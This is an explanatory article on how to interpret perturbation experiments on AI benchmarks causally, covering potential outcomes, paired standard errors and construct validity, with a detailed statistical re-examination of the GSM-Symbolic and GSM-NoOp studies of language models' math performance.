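# Causal interpretation of perturbation experiments on AI benchmarks

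## What a perturbation experiment on a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of questions with known correct answers that researchers use to score an AI system. Most current benchmarks test large language models, programs that take in text and write a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A question with its correct answer is called an item, and the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. GSM8K, a widely used collection of short grade-school math word problems, is typical. The model's reply to each problem ends in a number, and a program checks whether that number matches the correct answer.

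In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes one thing in each benchmark item, such as a number, a name or a sentence, and the model answers both the original and the edited version, called the variant. The comparison is paired because every item appears in both versions. Researchers have changed the numbers in school mathematics problems (the GSM-Symbolic experiments are the best known), swapped the gender of patients in medical questions, and added hints to multiple-choice tests. These experiments are appealing partly because an accuracy score alone doesn't show why the model got an item right. If renaming the child who buys apples in a mathematics problem lowers the score, something other than arithmetic affected the model's answers.

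A perturbation experiment on a benchmark can support the claim that an edit changed a model's answers on the tested items. People often draw broader conclusions from it about how the model works internally, how it will behave in use, how models rank against each other, or what would happen on untested questions. Distinguishing these claims requires some vocabulary from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions.

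### Two outcomes for every item

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a model that he credits to Donald Rubin. In this model, every unit under study, such as a patient or a pupil, has two potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between the two. An effect is therefore always relative to some alternative, so "the drug helps" means that it helps compared with a placebo, or with nothing.

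On a benchmark, the unit is an item that a given model meets in a given setting. The setting covers everything else that bears on the reply, such as the instructions around the item, the tools the model may use and the amount of reasoning it writes out before answering. Let $Y_{i,m,s}(0)$ be the score of model $m$ on the original of item $i$ in setting $s$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let $Y_{i,m,s}(1)$ be its score on the variant. The average effect of the edit over $N$ items is

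$$\Delta(m,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Y_{i,m,s}(0) - Y_{i,m,s}(1)\bigr].$$

This is the accuracy drop, accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the variants. (Holland subtracts the control from the treatment; the order here is the reverse, so that a loss comes out positive.)

Once a study specifies the items, model and setting, $\Delta$ is an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. For example, *LeakScale* (2026) studies how exposure to benchmark material in training affects scores. It trains two add-ons for each model, one on each half of the material. For each family of related items, it takes the score with the add-on that was trained on the family's material and subtracts the score with the add-on that was not. Its estimand is the average of these differences across families, defined separately for each model and each of two programming domains.

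### Why a model can take both versions

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. Drug trials instead estimate the average effect by randomly giving some patients the drug and others a placebo. Holland allowed an exception for cases like a light switch, where one can try both positions. This approach assumes that the response to the control does not depend on when one applies it, and that trying the control first does not change the response to the treatment.

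Language models are almost like the light switch, because their weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one question to the next, and a fresh conversation carries no trace of the last. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) contrasts them with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and with medical treatments, which nobody can undo.

Some questions depend on an individual's outcomes both with and without a treatment, such as how many of the patients who would have stayed ill without a drug recover with it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that even a randomised trial does not settle such questions, because no patient is observed both with and without the drug. A benchmark item can be tested with and without an edit, so a researcher can count how many answers the edit changed from right to wrong and how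 many from wrong to right.

The assumptions can still fail if a company updates a hosted model between the runs of the original prompts and the variants, or if a chat product keeps a memory of earlier sessions. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which measured whether politeness changes the length of a model's replies, largely avoided the first problem by sending the polite and non-polite versions of each prompt to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time.

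Wang and colleagues list two more conditions. One unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome, and a treatment must not come in several versions under one name. Hosted models almost meet the first condition. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size or shape can change the order of the arithmetic and so occasionally change the reply. The second condition is harder to meet because an edit to a text always introduces some particular wording along with the factor of interest. This difficulty is central to the argument of *Compared to What?* (2026).

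### One hundred items

Suppose a model answers 100 items in both versions, once each, with these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 70 | 12 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 12 |

Accuracy is 82% on the originals and 76% on the variants, a drop of 6 points. The flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changed in either direction, is 18%, from 12 losses and 6 gains. The two figures can come far apart: an edit that broke 30 items and repaired 30 others would have a drop of zero and a flip rate of 60%. (The 18% counts changes between right and wrong. If the model gave two different wrong answers to some of the items in the last cell, a count of changed answers would come out higher.)

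Is a drop of 6 points more than luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar items, and works out how much an average would vary from one draw to the next. Give each item a difference of 1 if the edit broke it, −1 if the edit repaired it and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.06. The variance of the differences is

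$$\frac{18 - 100 \times 0.06^2}{99} \approx 0.178,$$

and the standard error of the mean, the typical size of its chance error, is $\sqrt{0.178/100} \approx 0.042$, or 4.2 points. The 95% interval is $6 \pm 1.96 \times 4.2$, which runs from about −2.3 to 14.3 points and includes zero. So the data fit a serious loss, and they also fit no loss or a slight gain.

Pairing reduced the standard error, which would have been about 5.7 points if the two accuracies had come from separate sets of 100 items. A cruder check, like the interval, does not rule out an average effect of zero. If the edit were as likely to repair an item as to break it, 18 flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time. With the same proportions, the interval would exclude zero at about 190 items.

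One hundred items is also a small sample for this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items and a single model, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons also fell short of 95% on small sets, and the paper recommends Bayesian intervals for paired data. In this example, a correction would most likely widen an interval that already includes zero, so it would not change the conclusion.

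### Random answers and chosen items

Chance affects the 4.2 points through both the choice of items and the model's own variability. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then, in most uses, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A parameter called temperature controls this sampling. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, at temperature zero the model should in theory always produce the most likely token, while above zero the same question can get different answers. The score on an item is then random, but the model has a stable probability of answering correctly, $p_i(0)$ for the original item and $p_i(1)$ for the variant. The estimand becomes the average of $p_i(0) - p_i(1)$.

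Randomness in a model's answers makes the flip rate especially unreliable as a measure of an edit's effect. A model might always get 64 of the 100 items right and guess on the other 36, with a 50% chance of getting each one right in either version. The edit has no effect on this model, but it would still average 82% on each version and flip on 18 items in a typical run. In about one run in five, the two accuracies would differ by 6 points or more. The results in the table above are consistent with such a model. A second run of the unedited originals would help a good deal, because flips between two runs of identical text show how many to expect from chance.

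Sampling more answers per item reduces this part of the noise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between items remain. Wang measured both kinds of noise over a very large number of model pairs and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from random answers is typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for comparing two models on one text, but the arithmetic is the same for a perturbation experiment, which compares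 one model on two texts.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in a model's replies, because doing so changes the thing under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true-or-false items. Its expected accuracy is 67% at the ordinary temperature but 75% at zero, where every chance above one half becomes a sure success. Temperature is therefore part of the setting $s$, and a drop in accuracy measured at zero need not equal the drop at the temperature people use. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't guarantee identical replies. *M-GATE* (2026), drawing on work by Atil and colleagues, reports that accuracy varies by a few points across repeated runs at nominally fixed settings, most of all for models that reason at length. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared computed token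 probabilities across graphics chips and batch sizes, and found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all.

How much of this belongs in the error bar depends on what the researcher wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of items like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and the same is true of one model's results on two versions of a text. If the researcher cares only about these 100 items and the model gives the same answers on every run, the drop is 6 points with no interval. The interval from −2.3 to 14.3 applies when the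 researcher wants to generalize to similar items.

Many studies use several variants of each item, but ten rewordings of one problem are not ten independent problems. Miller computed standard errors that account for this clustering on real benchmarks and found them up to three times as large as the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If this is right, a fair number of published drops are less certain than they appear.

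### What more data cannot fix

All the uncertainty discussed so far comes from estimation, and more items and runs reduce it. Identification is a separate problem. An estimand is identified if the design and its assumptions would determine its value given unlimited data. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge biased towards long replies. If the judge's scores are the only evidence, the effect of a design change on what users get is not identifiable, and collecting more scores only estimates the biased figure more precisely.

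If a researcher measures the effect of irrelevant information by adding an irrelevant sentence to each benchmark item, each item also becomes longer. Length is then a confound, a second difference between the compared conditions that could itself produce the result. Testing a million items would give a very precise estimate of the effect of adding the sentences, but it wouldn't show how much of that effect is due to irrelevance and how much to length.

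Pairing removes one large class of confounds. Frauen and colleagues describe a service that routes harder queries to its larger model, so a simple comparison of its logs may make the larger model look worse. A paired experiment compares each item with its own edited version, so the item's difficulty cancels. However, pairing does not remove confounding from a difference that always accompanies the edit.

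Even a clean edit can affect the score in several ways. The total effect includes all of them, while the direct effect is the part that does not pass through a named intermediate variable. For example, if a system looks up documents before it answers, rewording a question may change which documents it retrieves and also how the model interprets them. Write $Y(v,d)$ for the score when the question is in version $v$ and the documents are those that version $d$ would retrieve, with 0 for the original and 1 for the variant. The total drop is the average of $Y(0,0) - Y(1,1)$, and the direct drop is the average of $Y(0,0) - Y(1,0)$. Suppose accuracy is 82% on the originals, 76% on the variants, and 80% on the variants when the researcher supplies the original documents. Then 2 of the 6 points are direct, and the other 4 come from the change in documents. Two ordinary runs are enough to measure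 the total effect, but measuring the direct effect requires a third run in which the researcher controls the documents. Without that run, the researcher would have to rely on assumptions to estimate the direct effect.

### What the score stands for

Even a large, repeatable drop that is free of confounds is still a drop in a score, and the researcher usually wants to draw a conclusion about an ability. That conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait that its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K as an illustration. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but its items also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a lower score on edited items could come from any of the three.

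External validity concerns whether an effect found with these items, models and conditions holds for others. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Its problems may properly measure reasoning with such numbers, but the results would not predict performance on problems with larger ones.

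The same researchers carried out the broadest check so far of how benchmark makers handle these questions. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut those to 522 after a trial on 50 human-labelled articles. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark claimed to measure and on its tasks, scoring and conclusions.

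Only 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning whatever datasets were available. The interval around the 6 points in the worked example depends on the assumption that the items were drawn at random from a population of similar items, and with a convenience sample nobody can say what that population is.

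For most articles in the review, a single reviewer filled in the questionnaire. Two reviewers covered the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The corpus leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also consists of papers that introduce benchmarks, so the 16.0% is not a rate for perturbation experiments, which compare two conditions and may do better. But perturbation experiments take their items from these benchmarks, so any doubt about what the original items measure also applies to the variants.

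### Four further claims

The estimand of the 100-item experiment is $\Delta(m,s)$, which covers one model, one setting, and either those items or the population they were drawn from. Four other claims often accompany such a result, and each has its own estimand.

A claim about mechanism describes the internal process by which the model turns an input into an answer, for instance that it matches surface patterns instead of working through the problem. Let $h(v)$ be a specific internal state of the model when it reads version $v$. The estimand is the average of $Y(0,h(0)) - Y(0,h(1))$, the loss when the text stays in its original form and only the internal state changes to what the variant would have produced. Inputs and outputs alone do not determine this quantity, since many different internal processes could produce 12 losses and 6 gains.

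For deployment, the estimand is the average effect of the same change over the requests people send, weighted by how often each kind occurs, in the finished product's setting $s'$. The outcome may also have to change. For example, patients care about the treatment they receive, and a multiple-choice answer is at best a proxy for it.

The claim that one model is more sensitive to an edit than another is about an interaction, $\Delta(m_1,s) - \Delta(m_2,s)$, with both models tested on the same items and the same edit. If one model's score drops by 6 points and the other's by 2, the estimated difference is 4 points, and that estimate needs its own standard error. It isn't enough to show that the confidence interval for the first drop excludes zero while the interval for the second includes it.

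The last claim is about where the items came from. Templates, programs and language models now produce many benchmark items, and a researcher who finds a drop on these synthetic items may want to claim that it also occurs on items people write. The estimand is then $\Delta_H(m,s)$, the average effect over a stated population of human-written items. The claim that the result carries over means that $\Delta_S(m,s) - \Delta_H(m,s)$, the synthetic drop minus the human-written one, is close to zero. An experiment on synthetic items alone estimates $\Delta_S(m,s)$ but provides no data on $\Delta_H(m,s)$.

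## Changing the numbers in school mathematics problems

The best-known perturbation experiment on a benchmark changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems to see whether models would still solve them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 problems at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, each with a range or list of values, and includes a few conditions that keep the arithmetic sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then fills in new values. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find the number of balls in the tube (14). One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, which makes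 the answer 90.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 variants per template, 5,000 in all, and arranged them into 50 test sets, each with one variant from every template. They checked ten variants from every template by hand and also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Every prompt included eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their steps before the answer. The researchers set the temperature to zero, except for two OpenAI models that did not allow it.

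### What 25 models scored

Of the 25 models, 21 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. A selection of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | 100 originals | Mean of 50 variant sets | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
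| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues count 21 models whose original score is above the variant scores. In their full table, the variant mean is lower than the original score for 22 of the 25 models, though the gap for GPT-4o is 0.1 points. They also stress how much scores varied between variant sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst of the 50 sets were about 15 points apart.

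Further runs changed only the names or only the numbers. The original score was close to the middle of the variant scores when only the names changed, but not when only the numbers changed. A model could show this pattern because it had memorised the answers, or because it sets up every problem correctly but makes more mistakes on harder arithmetic.

The table lists seven base models alongside versions trained further to follow instructions. In five of the seven pairs, both models have the same mean and standard deviation on the variants, to the last printed digit. Two different models would hardly ever agree that closely, so one model's variant figures in each of these pairs were probably copied from the other's. The study's two most extreme results, a 24.4-point drop for the base Gemma 7B and a 13.6-point gain for the base Llama 3 8B, come from these pairs.

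### From lower scores to a claim about reasoning

The paper defines logical reasoning as the process of using logical steps to reach a new goal. It argues, roughly, that because the variants need the same steps as the originals, a solver that follows those steps should do equally well on the originals and on every set of variants. The models did worse on the variants, and their scores varied from set to set, so the researchers hypothesize that the models match each question to similar ones in their training data. They also mention a second possibility, that some GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data and inflated the original scores.

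In the terms of the previous section, the experiment estimates $\Delta(m,s)$, but the conclusion is about mechanism. Drawing that conclusion requires two further premises, both of which critics have attacked: that the new numbers don't make the problems harder in any other way, and that a reasoning system would make almost no slips.

A related experiment changed the number of clauses. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 84.4% with one clause removed to 79.1% on the ordinary variants, 68.1% with one clause added and 41.8% with two. The spread across sets grew as well, which Mirzadeh and colleagues read as a sign that pattern-matching becomes harder. But extra clauses usually mean extra steps, so these variants test a harder task, and lower scores on them don't distinguish a poor reasoner from a fair one. (o1-preview stayed between 92.7% and 95.4% throughout.)

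### Is the drop larger than chance?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) first argued that the variation should not be surprising. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering each of $N$ questions correctly, independently of the others, its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with variance $Np(1-p)$. For 100 questions and a chance of 80%, the standard deviation is 4 points. Most of the table's values are smaller. Problems differ in difficulty, so the score on a set that always contains the same 100 templates varies less than the formula implies.

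The same formula predicts more spread as accuracy falls towards 50%, and Ivanova and colleagues call the growing spread on longer problems a trivial consequence of it. The formula gets the direction right, but it explains only part of the increase for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It predicts a rise from 3.6 to 4.9 points between the shortest and longest problems, whereas the reported spread rises from 2.4 to 6.0.

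They then tested the drop for each model separately with Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. Two of these four models are the base models with the suspect rows.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in the appendices of a later version. They had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as a fixed number and compares it with the mean of the 50 variant scores. By that test, the difference is significant for nearly all the models they show. They accept that the results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and leave the choice of assumptions to the reader.

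The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 87 on the originals and averaged 79.1 on the variants, a gap of 7.9 points. The t-test divides this gap by the standard error of the variant mean, $2.99/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.42$, so the gap comes to almost 19 standard errors. But this treats the original score as if it had no sampling error, although it rests on a single set of numbers for each problem. A two-sample test includes that error, which raises the standard error to about 4.1 points. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. This test errs in the other direction, because it ignores the pairing between originals and variants.

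A third comparison keeps the 100 templates fixed and treats the original numbers as one more draw from them. The gap is then 2.6 times the standard deviation of the 50 sets, and fewer than one draw in a hundred would lie that far from the mean. By this measure the original questions were unusually easy for Gemma. Leaked questions or easier numbers could explain this, and the calculation can't distinguish between them.

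In their appendices, Mirzadeh and colleagues also reply that an ideal reasoner has no success rate on a given problem, because it either understands the problem and solves every version, or does not and solves none. Such a reasoner should always solve a renamed version of a problem it has solved, but they show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes fails to, even when the numbers stay the same. This shows that the model is not an ideal reasoner, but not that it is pattern-matching, since any solver that occasionally miscopies or misreads would fail the same test. Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that people with scratch paper would very rarely slip on such sums, while Ivanova and colleagues assume that people do slip, but neither group measured this.

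### A model with a separate difficulty for every template

The most thorough re-analysis is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the 21 open-weight models on the same 100 originals and 5,000 variants to get results for each question, which Ivanova and colleagues had lacked.

The 51 versions of the toy problem form a cluster, since a model that finds the original easy will tend to find the variants easy too. Długosz and colleagues handled this with a mixed model, a regression that combines effects common to all the data with effects peculiar to each group. For question $j$ from template $t$, let $p_{tj}$ be the chance that a given language model answers correctly. Then

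$$\log\frac{p_{tj}}{1-p_{tj}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{tj} + u_t .$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and odds of 1 mean an even chance. $V_{tj}$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The template's intercept, $u_t$, raises or lowers the odds for all 51 versions of one problem. In the model, these intercepts follow a bell curve across templates. The quantity of interest is $\beta_1$, usually reported as the odds ratio $e^{\beta_1}$. An odds ratio of 1 means that an original and its variants have the same odds.

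For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, the estimated odds ratio is 0.50. If this model has an even chance of answering the original toy problem correctly, its odds on a variant fall from 1 to 0.5, and its chance of a correct answer falls from 50% to 33%. On an easier problem that it solves 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, and the chance falls only to 82%. Differences between templates are much larger than the effect of changing the numbers. The standard deviation of $u_t$ for the same model is 2.25, so the odds of a correct answer are more than nine times as high on a template one standard deviation easier than average as on an average template.

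To measure uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap over templates. They drew 100 templates at random with replacement, kept every question from each drawn template, and refitted the regression, repeating this 2,000 times for each model. The middle 95% of the estimates forms the confidence interval, and the p-value is twice the share of estimates on the less common side of zero. The researchers had first fitted each regression only once and relied on a standard approximation, but they switched to the bootstrap after some fits failed to converge and reviewers asked for more checks. The two methods disagreed about significance in 14 of 132 estimates.

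Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change:

| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | p | p after correction | Odds ratio, number size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.66 |
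| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.49 |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.58 |

The paper's headline figure of eight models with significant results is not corrected for testing 20 models. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one false alarm is likely even if no model has a real effect. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After this correction, only Phi-2's result remains significant.

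The suspect rows for base Gemma 7B and base Llama 3 8B also changed in the rerun. Gemma lost 0.3 points instead of the 24.4 in the original study, and Llama lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. Długosz and colleagues suggest that updated model files are the main cause of the discrepancies. Copied rows seem more likely, because the largest discrepancies are all in base models whose variant scores were identical to those of the instruction-tuned version.

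### Twelve non-significant results and nineteen declines

The variants may also have affected the other 12 models. Mathstral 7B dropped by 6.9 points, with an odds ratio of 0.47 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.96), and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B dropped by 7.1 points, with an odds ratio of 0.48 (0.21 to 1.07). Only the first result is significant, yet the estimates are practically the same. Even for Gemma 7B, where the measured drop is close to zero, the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.71, so the data don't exclude a near-halving of the odds.

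To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to set bounds beforehand on what counts as negligible and then find an interval that lies wholly within them. Each template has 50 variants but only one original problem, and the 100 originals account for most of the uncertainty. Adding templates would therefore narrow the intervals, while adding more variants would help very little.

The direction of the changes is also evidence. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. If each model had an independent, even chance of moving up or down, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 100,000. But the models' results are not independent, for two reasons. They all answered the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be easier than a typical draw from the templates, the whole group would decline together. Many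 also share a developer and similar training data. Ivanova and colleagues addressed the second problem by choosing seven models from different families and versions, once taking the largest and once the smallest. A paired test across the seven gave two-sided p-values of 0.047 and 0.078, which they call weak evidence of a decline. Their selection does not address the first problem, because the seven models still share all their items.

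So the variants were probably harder than the originals for this group of models, whether the cause lies in the models' training or in the numbers.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The toy template shows how the numbers might be the cause. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that its printed ranges exclude the original problem's values. The total must be between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200, but the original values were 62 and 14. This is odd because Mirzadeh and colleagues say they checked that the original values satisfy every condition in the template.

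To see how much this could matter, Ivanova and colleagues measured how accuracy on bare addition falls as numbers get longer, and estimated the chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original values. This 4.5-point gap isn't far from the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates are based on a single template and on sums tested outside word problems.

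Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this worry. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a solution with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by just under 2 percentage points. They also counted the digits in the answers and found more three-digit answers in the variants, but judged the overall range similar.

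Długosz and colleagues looked instead at the whole numbers in the question texts and found a clear shift. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. They then measured each question's number load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n .$$

Each extra digit adds about 1. For the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, the load is $1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14$. For the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238, it is $1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 = 7.38$. A second regression adds this measure to the first one:

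$$\log\frac{p_{tj}}{1-p_{tj}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{tj} + \beta_2(\gamma_{tj}-\bar\gamma) + u_t ,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average load. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, each extra unit of load multiplies the odds by 0.77. The toy variant carries 2.24 units more than the original, which multiplies the odds by $0.77^{2.24} \approx 0.56$. An even chance on the original would drop to 36% through number size alone. The remaining variant effect, an odds ratio of 0.66, would bring it down to 27%. As it happens, this model got the variant wrong in the rerun. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 (the sum is 148), subtracted the total from that, arrived at −80 and declared the problem faulty.

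Number load had a significant effect on four of the eight models, before correction. When the regression adjusts for it, the variant effect is no longer significant in Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Gemma 2B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for the significance in half of the cases. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that number size explains the whole effect in those models. Their odds ratios moved towards 1 but stayed well below it. In Gemma 2B, for example, the ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.49. Adjusting for number size removed between about a fifth and a half of the effect on the logarithmic scale. The estimates for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B hardly changed.

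Whether number size counts as a confound depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what happens when these templates supply new numbers can include it in the total effect. For the claim that models fail because the values are unfamiliar, it is a confound, and the edit is a compound treatment, one that changes the intended factor together with something else. A regression corrects for this only as well as its measure of difficulty allows, and $\gamma$ leaves out fractions, decimals and carrying. It would be cleaner to build variants in which every new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. (Stolfo and colleagues' earlier decomposition of such effects belongs with the comparison of model sizes.)

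### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two asked for solutions in reworded or more structured prose. The other two asked for a short Python program, which an interpreter then ran, so the model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out.

With the program formats, number load had no significant effect on any of the eight models. Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points became a gain of 3.6 in one program format and a loss of 2.2 in the other, but with structured prose the drop was still 17.0 points. This is the study's best evidence that arithmetic was a particular model's weak point, because the drop disappeared when the experiment removed the arithmetic.

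For other models, the results across formats are harder to interpret because changing the format also changes much else. Llama 3 8B fell from 55% on the originals to 21% with reworded prose and often returned nothing. Phi-2 left many questions unanswered, but only in the original format. Selection is also a problem, because the researchers picked these eight models for their large drops in the original format, and effects picked for their size tend to shrink when measured again, whatever the format.

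The paper uses these patterns to assign each model a probable weakness, such as trouble keeping track of which value belongs to which object, or reliance on learnt patterns. Długosz and colleagues say these are hypotheses, and confirming them would take experiments on the models' internal states. They criticise Mirzadeh and colleagues for inferring a mechanism from scores, but their own labels are also inferred from scores.

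### Adding a clause that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues' second dataset, GSM-NoOp, produced much larger drops in accuracy. Each of its problems contains an extra statement that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

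GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems, compared with 94.9% on the ordinary variants. o1-preview scored 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Nobody disputes that the drops are real. Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests and found that all 25 models did significantly worse than on the originals.

Shi and colleagues had found similar losses in 2023 when they added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025). Accuracy fell even on problems that the models had solved without the added sentences. Worked examples that contained irrelevant sentences helped in that study. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried the same remedy, but of the two models they report, Llama 3 8B scored the same as before and Phi-3 scored slightly lower. Eight solved versions of the same problem, all without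 the extra clause, did not help these two models either, although some weaker models improved a good deal.

How to interpret these drops depends on whether each variant still has one correct reading. The kiwi problem arguably does, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. In a less clear example, the question is how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer leaves out the donation, but the question presents it as a condition, and o1-mini and o1-preview both took it into account. People seldom attach a condition to a question unless they want it considered. A solver who acts on that expectation is marked wrong, so the item measures both reasoning and how literally the solver reads a school problem.

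Testing people would help to show whether the models or the official answers are wrong. If adults who solve the original kiwi and sourdough problems almost perfectly also subtract the donated loaves, the official answer is doubtful. If they ignore the clause about the donation, the models' answers look more like mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that such variability would not be expected from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not give the problems to pupils.

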